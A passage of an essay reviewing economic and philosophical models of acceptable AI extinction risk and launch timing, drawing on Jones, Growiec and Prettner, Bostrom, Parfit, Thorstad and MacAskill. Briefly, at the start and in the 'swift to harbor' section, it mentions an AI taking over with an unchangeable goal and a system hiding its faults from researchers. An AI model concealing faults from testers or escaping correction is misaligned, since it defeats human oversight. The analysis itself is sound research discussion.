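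They describe several ways in which putting an AI in charge could end in disaster. The AI might not care about people at all. It might maximise too narrow a measure of human consumption and cut the supply of something left out, such as fresh water, or maximise too broad a measure that includes something deadly. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they killed everyone, or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it. Maximising too narrow a measure is an extreme version of the problem with using output as a proxy for well-being. A government that aims at GDP can notice what it has neglected and change course, but people might be unable to change the goal of an AI that had taken over.

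Growiec and Prettner then compare total welfare with and without the takeover. Their preferred case has a curvature (θ) of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%. In that case, the planner accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The figure appears as 0.0028% in one passage, but as 0.28% in the table and the later discussion. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner builds the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If a small immediate risk comes with a chance of disaster after 50 years, the chance of the later disaster must be below about 1.2%. If the danger keeps growing as consumption grows, the planner never builds the AI.

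The 196-year limit comes more from discounting than from AI. At a discount rate of 3% a year, well-being 196 years from now counts for about 0.3% as much as well-being today. A planner will therefore accept certain extinction that far in the future, despite accepting almost no risk of it now.

### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

With γ = 2, Jones accepts a 4.9% risk for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner accept only about 0.001% for 30% growth. Their discount rates differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 4,000 times. The gap exists mainly because they assign very different values to being alive.

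Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and set utility at zero at that minimum. Their cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum. That figure looks like an American's yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at a dollar a year. With people this far above subsistence and a curvature of 1.5 or 2, utility is already almost at its maximum, so AI can add hardly any more.

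At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's calibration. Over 40 years, it comes to roughly $800 million per life, or 80 times the value that US policy uses. Putting Jones's figure of six into the same welfare comparison, with the same discount rate and growth rates, changes the cutoffs a great deal:

| Curvature | Value of a year of life that Growiec and Prettner's figures imply | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a year is worth six times consumption |
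|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

With this change, the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction also falls from 196 years to about 63. A more realistic subsistence level has a similar effect. If people needed $1,000 a year to survive, a year of life would be worth about 12 times consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and the cutoff would be about 9%.

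So the claim that a planner with realistic preferences would accept almost no risk depends on a value of life far higher than people's own choices suggest. The finding that the planner becomes much more cautious as the curvature rises above 1 is more secure, because it holds in both columns of cutoffs. At a curvature of 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and Growiec and Prettner agree that this assumption can reverse their conclusion and make a large gamble worthwhile.

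They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. They do this only for a curvature of 1, because at higher values the planner either refuses to build the AI or would give up almost everything. Facing a 10% chance of immediate extinction, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever. If the chance of initial misalignment were 1%, with another 1% chance of a disaster 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% a year at all the growth and discount rates they tried.

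At 30% growth, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to their earlier level in about seven years. The first year would be very hard, since an American who now consumes $47,000 would have less than $6,000. These figures are the most that complete safety would be worth. How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the danger, which is the subject of Jones's 2025 paper.

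The calculations leave out longer lives. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI could also reduce other dangers to humanity, such as pandemics, and treat this as equivalent to Jones's halving of the death rate. They reply that the dangers AI could remove are tiny compared with those it would add, since humanity would probably survive for hundreds of thousands of years if it faced only natural threats. That is a good answer about asteroids and volcanoes, but not about cancer and heart disease, which were Jones's point, because a person's chance of dying in a given year is thousands of times higher than the chance that a natural disaster will kill everyone.

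### Choosing the curvature

In Jones's model, the cutoff for 10% growth falls from 35% when γ is near 1 to 10% at γ = 1.5 and 1.9% at γ = 3. Surveys of AI researchers put the danger in roughly the same range, so people can get the answer they want by choosing γ.

Jones gives two reasons for choosing a γ above 1. Much of economics already uses one, and a γ of 1 or less would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption, which he finds "unappealing". Rejecting a formula because of what it implies is reasonable, but someone who chose γ partly because they disliked reckless gambles can't use the resulting cutoff as independent evidence that the gambles are reckless.

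These models also use a single number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value, how much people dislike risk, and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. Growiec and Prettner concede that a person's choices about saving may reveal little about the risk of extinction that humanity should accept. They prefer values above 1 because most estimates for individuals are above 1, but those estimates come from incomes that people have had. A γ that fits choices between $30,000 and $60,000 a year might be wrong for choices between $60,000 and $3 million. Present-day data cannot settle whether utility has a ceiling at incomes that nobody has reached, though the evidence on income and well-being, covered in a later section, is somewhat relevant.

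It is also unclear what the ceiling would mean in practice. Jones's slides use the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which would add very little. Platypus Economics points out that material abundance also supports art and science and gives people more time with their children. If growth mainly brought new kinds of goods, well-being might keep rising long after people had enough of the existing ones.

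But part of the case for caution does not depend on γ. At today's American income, Jones's planner would refuse to start the AI at a yearly risk of 2% under all three values of γ, because each values a year of life at six times consumption. The 6 is also uncertain, but it comes from what people pay for safety, and doubling it would only halve the risk threshold. The refusal to take a 10% risk for infinite consumption, however, depends entirely on utility having a low ceiling.

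### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. This view has some merit. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case, so someone who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

The argument for taking risks to lengthen lives depends on treating extinction as equivalent to the same number of separate deaths. Cures prevent separate deaths, while a failed gamble kills everyone at once. If extinction is worse than that many separate deaths, the lives saved by cures can't be weighed one for one against the lives lost in extinction.

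The size of the correction is easy to calculate. Suppose the planner counts the loss from extinction as k times what Jones's model counts. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoffs become:

| Weight on extinction, k | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones) | 4.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |

With a weight of 10, an AI that doubled life expectancy would justify less risk than Jones allows for 10% growth alone. Longer lives would still raise the acceptable risk about eightfold, so the exception would be smaller but would remain.

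Growiec and Prettner suggest that extra concern about extinction would add to the discount rate, so their results already cover it. This doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their preferred case, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% slightly increases the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, from 0.22% to 0.28%, whereas a planner who especially feared extinction should accept less risk.

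*The Paradox of Doom*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025), offers a better reason for treating extinction differently: births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. This difference doesn't appear in Jones's model, where births are proportional to the number of people alive. If a tenth of the population dies, every later generation is also a tenth smaller, so the loss is exactly as large as a 10% chance of losing everyone. Real populations can recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but within a few centuries the population was larger than before. Extinction would leave nobody to have children, so the loss would include every generation that might have followed.

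## The case for counting people not yet born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. After a war that killed 99%, the survivors and their descendants could still have the rest of that history.

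He was right about what most people think. The British Psychological Society describes a study that put versions of his question to 1,251 members of the British public. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter said that the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

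Parfit thought that people with very different values could agree with him. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of all the happiness that later generations would have had. Someone who cares little about adding up happiness might care about art, science and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in each probably lie ahead. So a planner can put great weight on the future without being a utilitarian.

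William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) illustrates the possible number of future people with stick figures, each representing ten billion people, according to David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). About ten figures represent everyone who has lived so far. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years, each for a century, it would take five million figures to represent them, enough to fill 20,000 pages.

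### Ten million years for one percentage point

The number of people who could live in the future can look like a reason to hurry. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

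Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed. Suppose the future will last a billion years, with every year equally good. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of that future, while extinction loses all of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure higher because galaxies last for billions of years.

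This calculation gives every year the same weight, however far away it is. At a pure time preference of 2% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of only about six months. The calculation also assumes that waiting makes people safer.

Bostrom's argument for delay also requires that the benefits eventually arrive. A society that refused advanced technology forever would lose nearly all of the future he has in mind, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe. His argument therefore supports waiting until AI is safer, but not a permanent ban, unless people could reach a comparable future without AI.

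Bostrom gets a different answer for someone who cares only about people who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, if humanity went extinct, the six billion people alive in 2003 would lose an average of about 40 years of life each. He calls this a very important problem, but roughly as large as poverty and disease. And if new technology might let some living people survive for a very long time, living people have a reason to want it soon. He developed this argument further in a 2026 paper.

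### Making people happy and making happy people

Many people who would do a great deal to save a life feel no duty to create one. The best-known statement of this view comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A couple who decide against having a child do no wrong to anyone, however happy the child would have been. If Narveson is right, extinction is terrible because eight billion people would die, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

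Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* expresses the same doubt. Its writer has very mixed feelings about treating creating a good life as equal to preventing a death. He would still work on risks from AI, because he thinks they are large and neglected enough to matter even if far fewer people are counted.

John Broome, another philosopher, found neutrality appealing but could not make it consistent. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an excellent life, and the choice affects no one else. If adding a person is neutral, each outcome with the child is exactly as good as the outcome without the child. The two outcomes with the child must then be equally good, which can't be right, because the child is better off with the excellent life.

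A defender of neutrality can reply that worlds with and without the child cannot be ranked. Broome objects that this makes neutrality "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out real harm. If an AI makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and also leads to the birth of many happy people, the combination ought to be bad, because the harm is bad and the births are supposed to be neutral. But if worlds with different populations can't be ranked, nobody can call this outcome worse than leaving the AI off.

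Person-affecting views face another difficulty, because a policy can change who will exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands. The same people would have been born if he had checked, so he has clearly harmed them. But a national energy policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, until, two centuries later, everyone alive owes their existence to it. If the policy leads to a leak, the victims can't say they would have been better off under a safer one, since they would never have been born.

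Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit was sure there was some objection to the risky policy, but he never found the principle behind it, which he called Theory X. He suggested hiding the problem from officials who decide about nuclear energy, because they would choose better if they wrongly believed later victims would have a complaint.

Deploying a powerful AI would change who is born at least as much as an energy policy would. As Bostrom points out, hardly any future people would exist both with and without the AI, so their well-being gets almost no weight on a person-affecting view. Defenders of that view therefore have trouble condemning an AI that leaves humanity alive but much worse off in 300 years. Many of them make an exception for lives not worth living, but the exception doesn't cover lives that are merely much poorer than they could have been.

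The total view avoids this problem because it adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, regardless of who they are. But it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, he compared a world A with a world B that has twice as many people, whose lives are more than half as good. B contains more well-being in total. Repeating this step eventually produces an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and on the total view, this outcome is better than world A.

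A similar problem arises within one life. Parfit imagined choosing between fifty wonderful years and an endless life with a few small pleasures each day. Adding up the days favours the endless life, but he thought the fifty years were better. The example also casts some doubt on Jones's treatment of longer lives, in which a second century of life is worth as much per year as the first. That may be true if the extra years are as good, but adding up years cannot show that a person should want the longer life.

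### One gamble under four views

Two other views are meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per person, so a large population of barely happy people can't outweigh a smaller, happier one. But it implies that in a world of terrible suffering, adding people who suffer slightly less would be an improvement. The critical-level view counts a new life as good only if its well-being is above a set level, which implies that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse.

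An example shows how these views differ over AI. Suppose eight billion people are alive now and 80 billion more will be born if humanity survives. The life of someone alive now is worth 100 units without AI, 120 if AI works, and 50 if extinction cuts it short. Future lives are worth 120 with or without AI, because ordinary progress would eventually bring the same benefits. The critical level is 60, and the person-affecting view counts only people alive now.

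On the total view, success adds 20 units for each of eight billion people, or 160 billion. Extinction leaves 10,160 billion fewer units than success, so the cutoff is 160 divided by 10,160, or 1.6%. On the person-affecting view, the gain is the same but the loss is only 560 billion, so the cutoff is 29%.

The table also covers an AI that adds another 80 billion people to the future, with lives worth either 120 or 40 each:

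| View | Population unchanged | 80 billion extra lives worth 120 | 80 billion extra lives worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.6% | 49% | 25% |
| Average | 2.6% | 2.6% | refuses even at no risk |
| Critical-level | 3.0% | 49% | refuses even at no risk |
| Person-affecting | 29% | 29% | 29% |

When the population is unchanged, counting future people makes the planner far more cautious. Those people would have good lives anyway, so they gain nothing from the AI but could lose everything. The longer the future, the less risk the planner would accept. If the 80 billion people were replaced with the population represented by MacAskill's five million stick figures, the total view would accept a risk of only about one in 40 million.

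This caution depends on future people getting the benefits without the AI. If their lives without it would always be worth 100, the total view's cutoff rises from 1.6% to 17%. Jones's models are closer to this case than Bostrom's argument is, because an AI that permanently raises growth leaves every later generation better off than it would have been. So economists and philosophers who disagree about the acceptable risk may agree about the value of future people but disagree about what AI would do for them.

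### When a larger population favours the gamble

If AI would create more good lives, a planner who holds the total view has to count them as a benefit. In the example, doubling the number of future people raises the cutoff from 1.6% to 49%, so the planner would accept an almost even chance of killing everyone now alive in order to bring extra people into existence.

Jones's model includes a little of this effect, because longer lives mean more people alive at any time. But his AI leaves the birth rate alone. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thought that an AI able to double lifespans and deliver unlimited growth could surely change the birth rate too, especially if digital minds count as people. In harsimony's version, the population grows by 1% a year without AI and 2% with it. The post gives four cutoffs:

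| How the planner treats population | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model | 30% |
| AI doubles population growth, and everyone counts fully | 52% |
| The value of population rises with its logarithm | 36% |
| The value of extra people falls off faster still | 8% |

By harsimony's count, the median of a list of published estimates of the danger was 25%, which is below three of these four cutoffs.

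The 52% comes from the total view. A larger population after AI makes the future worth more, and the formula doesn't limit how much more. If Jones's discounting stays the same, a growth rate of 3% makes the discounted total infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. harsimony also notes that a planner who took such gambles repeatedly would be certain to lose one eventually.

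To avoid this, harsimony uses a logarithm to give each addition to the population less weight than the last. The logarithm comes from the Kelly criterion, a sensible rule for gamblers who want their money to grow without going broke. But that is no reason to think a person matters less because many others exist.

The numbers are also inconsistent. harsimony says that with 2% population growth, the lowest acceptable chance of survival is "basically zero", which would make the highest acceptable risk nearly 100%. The list of results puts that risk at 52%, which is probably right, since Jones's figures give about 54%.

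The logarithmic result depends on whether the planner counts people singly or in billions, though this choice should not affect how much risk people ought to face. harsimony's simplified formula sets the starting population to 1. With a discount rate of 3%, which matches Jones's discounting, this gives a cutoff of about 53%. If the planner enters eight billion instead, the cutoff falls to about 10%. The reported 36% lies between the two.

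The 8% cutoff has little to do with population. When harsimony uses the actual number of people alive today, faster population growth makes no visible difference, and the lowest acceptable chance of survival stays at 92%. The cutoff is close to the 7.1% that Jones gets for infinite consumption with no change in lifespans. None of the four figures is a reliable guide to how much risk to accept. But the exercise shows that a planner who counts future people can accept more risk than one who doesn't.

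### How long the future is likely to last

Bostrom's comparison treats the future as a prize that humanity wins by surviving the present danger. Thorstad objects that other dangers will follow. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

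With a 20% risk each century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth almost a thousand.

In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century, however large the risk was. This is because a high risk means humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, while a low risk leaves little to remove. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% for one century removes one-twentieth of it, which is worth five years of human existence. Bostrom's figure for a reduction of one percentage point was more than 10 million years.

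Thorstad's model is deliberately simple, but adding growth doesn't justify the largest estimates. Suppose the value of future centuries rises in proportion to their distance from now, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times as much as this one. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as this century. A "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, could justify the largest estimates. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160 times as much as this century. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth as much as this century.

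Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settlements in space would reduce the risk that far. Several nations already have at least 5% of the world's people, so he estimates that if nations united and acted for humanity as a whole, reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times more important to those nations. He thinks lasting safety would need a far larger change.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, which is a large omission here. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Larks complained that AI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to lower every risk to almost zero forever. An AI that permanently halved a risk of 20% a century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries' worth to nine. Wei Dai replied that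 a risk of 10% a century is unlikely to last, because a civilisation that has discovered nearly every possible technology can build defences against the known threats without fear of new ones.

Matthew Rendall defends space settlement in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), arguing that if humanity had many settlements, some would probably cut themselves off from the rest, and only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Settlement protects better against plagues and wars than against AI. One commenter replied that an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could probably also reach colonies elsewhere in the solar system, which would be more fragile.

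*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies instead that many catastrophes would not kill everyone. A nuclear war might end civilisation but leave survivors whose descendants live on for a very long time. If so, the chance of extinction in each century could be much lower than the chance of catastrophe, and the future correspondingly longer.

Thorstad also questions how many people there will be. With a 20% risk each century, the number of MacAskill's stick figures, each standing for 10 billion people, would fall from five million to about four. Even without that risk, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that no more than 20 to 30 billion people, or two to three figures, are still to be born if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. Thorstad acknowledges that long-range projections can be wrong, and he leaves out digital minds.

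Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that such a cut is larger than it sounds, because humanity would have to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century, and keep it there, to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting the billion years Bostrom assumes. People today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over what it will be in a million years.

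If Thorstad is right, the cutoff of one in 40 million is far too strict, but counting future people still lowers the acceptable risk considerably. In the example above, if AI does not change the population, the highest acceptable risk on the total view is 4.5% with 25 billion future lives and 3% with 40 billion, compared with 29% on the person-affecting view.

Defenders of the larger estimates can also appeal to uncertainty. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology might create an immense amount of welfare even if humanity eventually dies out. Suppose there is a 1% chance of five million units of welfare and a 99% chance of three. The expected amount is about 50,000 units, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability has to accept that result. Someone who thinks small chances of enormous outcomes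 shouldn't settle every decision can reject it, but then needs another rule for weighing a small chance of extinction.

### Survival without a good future

All these estimates assume that future lives will be good. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that when Parfit returned to the question in 2011, he wrote only that people's descendants might make the future very good. Other writers expect humans to keep causing so much animal suffering that extinction might be better. Humans may also treat digital minds as tools. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, worries that treating extinction as the worst of all outcomes seems to favour survival even where survival makes things much worse for many people.

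A future can also be worth having and still fall far short of what was possible. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but its future would then be only 10% as good as the best it could achieve. Removing the risk to survival would add 2% of the best possible value, because it raises the chance of a future worth 10% by 20 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, because it gives an 80% chance of gaining the remaining 90%.

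On these figures, the potential gain from flourishing is 36 times the gain from survival. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk altogether. MacAskill says the figures are close to his own views, but the 10% is a judgement about futures nobody has seen. If it were 50%, the gain from flourishing would be four times the gain from survival.

He gives such a low figure because several things may have to go right together. The full series, *Better Futures*, treats the value of a future as a product of factors, so a serious failure in one can remove most of the value the others would have added. A society might be rich, peaceful and free, yet mistreat billions of digital minds or leave most of space unused. If five factors each reached 60% of their best level, the future would have about 8% of its best possible value.

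This gives the planner another reason for care, one unrelated to extinction. Suppose rushing AI leads to a future worth 10% of the best possible, while going slower leads to one worth 12.5%. A planner who holds the total view and doesn't discount the future would then refuse to rush even if the AI posed no risk to anyone's life. Bostrom's comparison also applies here. Over a billion years, improving the future by one part in 100 million would make up for a ten-year delay.

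It is much less clear that delay would have that effect. MacAskill suggests several things that might help, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them correctable, and deciding carefully who may use the resources of space. But he considers the difficulty of making lasting progress the strongest objection to his approach. He claims only that improving the future is in the same range of priority as survival, and he isn't confident that it should come first. People who want to lock in bad values could also use the ten extra years.

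## The case for counting only people now alive

Everyone now alive will die eventually, even if AI never kills anyone. A planner who counts only these people cares about how much longer they live and how well their lives go. Well-being counts apart from output on this view too, and writers have used the view to argue both for building advanced AI soon and for spending heavily to make it safer.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

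Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure most of what kills them, including old age. He compares building it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will otherwise die within months, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play.

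His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone's chance of dying would stay at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability δ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

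(1 − δ) · 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success gave people only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life:

δ* = 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life. With 60 years and life twice as good, the cutoff is 67%.

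Output does not appear in this formula, so an AI that made everyone rich without making their lives longer or better would justify no risk. The 97% is an extreme case of the exception for longer lives in Jones's earlier model, where halving the death rate raised the cutoff to 29%. Bostrom assumes superintelligence would divide the death rate by 35, and this simple model has no discounting.

Bostrom notes that δ can also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A launch could therefore pass the test even if few people would call it a success. For example, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each would pass, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42.

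### How long to wait

A heart patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but some people die while they wait. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, the planner should launch when

r · δ = m₀(1 − δ) − m₁

The left side is the risk that waiting a little longer would remove. The right side is the chance of dying during that wait, which deprives a person of the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The small term m₁ accounts for the life people enjoy while they wait.

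Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year, and the launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also gives each person a 2% chance of missing a launch that would have saved them. The planner should wait only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year removes five points of risk, and the chance of missing a launch that would have saved them is just over 1%, so the planner should wait 9.4 years, until the risk is 19%.

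*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
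| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little and the planner should usually launch at once.

Bostrom then adds three adjustments. He applies a pure time preference of 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good, and lets extra years of life lose some of their value as lives get longer. With a 10% yearly fall in risk, the delays become:

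| What the planner takes into account | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also a doubled quality of life | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also a diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait here because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. It has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where a 3% rate lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. But discounting can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

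Even an unlimited improvement in quality of life would not justify launching at every level of risk. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, the planner should launch immediately only if the risk is below 34%. Above that level, waiting a little improves the odds of getting the same benefit.

The adjustment for the diminishing value of extra years is small. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which comes from health economics and applies to years of life, not consumption. Ignoring discounting, someone with this curvature would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom says few people would take such a gamble at 50%, and many would probably refuse it at 40% too.

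A larger problem is the death rate. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that someone with 40 years left has the same chance of dying every year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people's deaths are decades away, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than the model implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, the planner facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. This slightly overstates the delay, because death rates would rise as today's population aged. But the correction still matters more than any of the three adjustments, and it strengthens the case for waiting.

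The risk can also still be high after the best delay. With all three adjustments, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner launches when it is still 21%. If the risk fell by half each year, it would be 4% at launch.

### Swift to harbor

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate rate until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, and then to speed up because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

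In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the planner should pause for about four months once the system is ready. The pause should last 1.3 years if today's risk is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

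With a starting risk of 20%, a planner who could also speed up development would launch 1.3 years from now instead of 5.3. This would raise the risk at launch from about 8% to about 10%. The planner would accept the added risk because the finished system makes rapid safety progress possible and because people would die during the four extra years of waiting.

This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards a capable system and be ready to pause before putting it into full use. The advice depends on the burst of safety progress happening. If the finished system could hide its faults from researchers, for example, access to it might help much less than Bostrom assumes.

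Testing makes a fixed date less useful. In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know whether the risk starts at 1%, 99% or somewhere in between, and learns about it by running tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause by about a year and a half and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, testing leads to earlier launches, since a planner who sees good results has less reason to wait.

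The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live through a long delay, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. Bostrom argues that the launch should come sooner if society gives extra weight to the worst-off. But someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little value should prefer a later date, because young people could lose decades while old people would gain little. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

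He leaves out future generations, as well as subjects he calls "arcane", such as digital minds and the possibility that people live in a simulation. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do harm. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

### What people alive today care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worries that policymakers will remember Bostrom's conclusion and forget its limits. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom could say he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies, but Häggström thinks Bostrom should still take responsibility for publishing that analysis now and leaving the question of future generations for later.

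A reader made a similar complaint in the comments on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper that way. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately. Philosophers often study views separately like this, and the paper's subtitle does include the words "existing people". But most readers will probably remember his comparison with surgery, which leaves out future generations.

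A more serious objection is that people alive today care about more than their own lives. The same reader pointed out that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

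Bostrom's answer about parents and children works only for relatives who are already alive. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's analysis leaves out this preference. A planner who counts only living people can still respect what they want for future generations. The future then matters because living people care about it, even if unborn people have no claim of their own.

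A fairly small concern for the future makes a large difference to how long a planner would wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a planner who cares only about life expectancy waits 9.4 years and launches at a risk of 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect humanity's future, the planner could wait about 20 years, and the risk would fall to 6%.

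Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. They would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Past generations never faced this exact choice, because they had no technology that offered 1,400 more years of life. But if ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction, the chance that anyone would be alive today would be 11%, and on the person-affecting view none of those generations would have had a reason to care about that.

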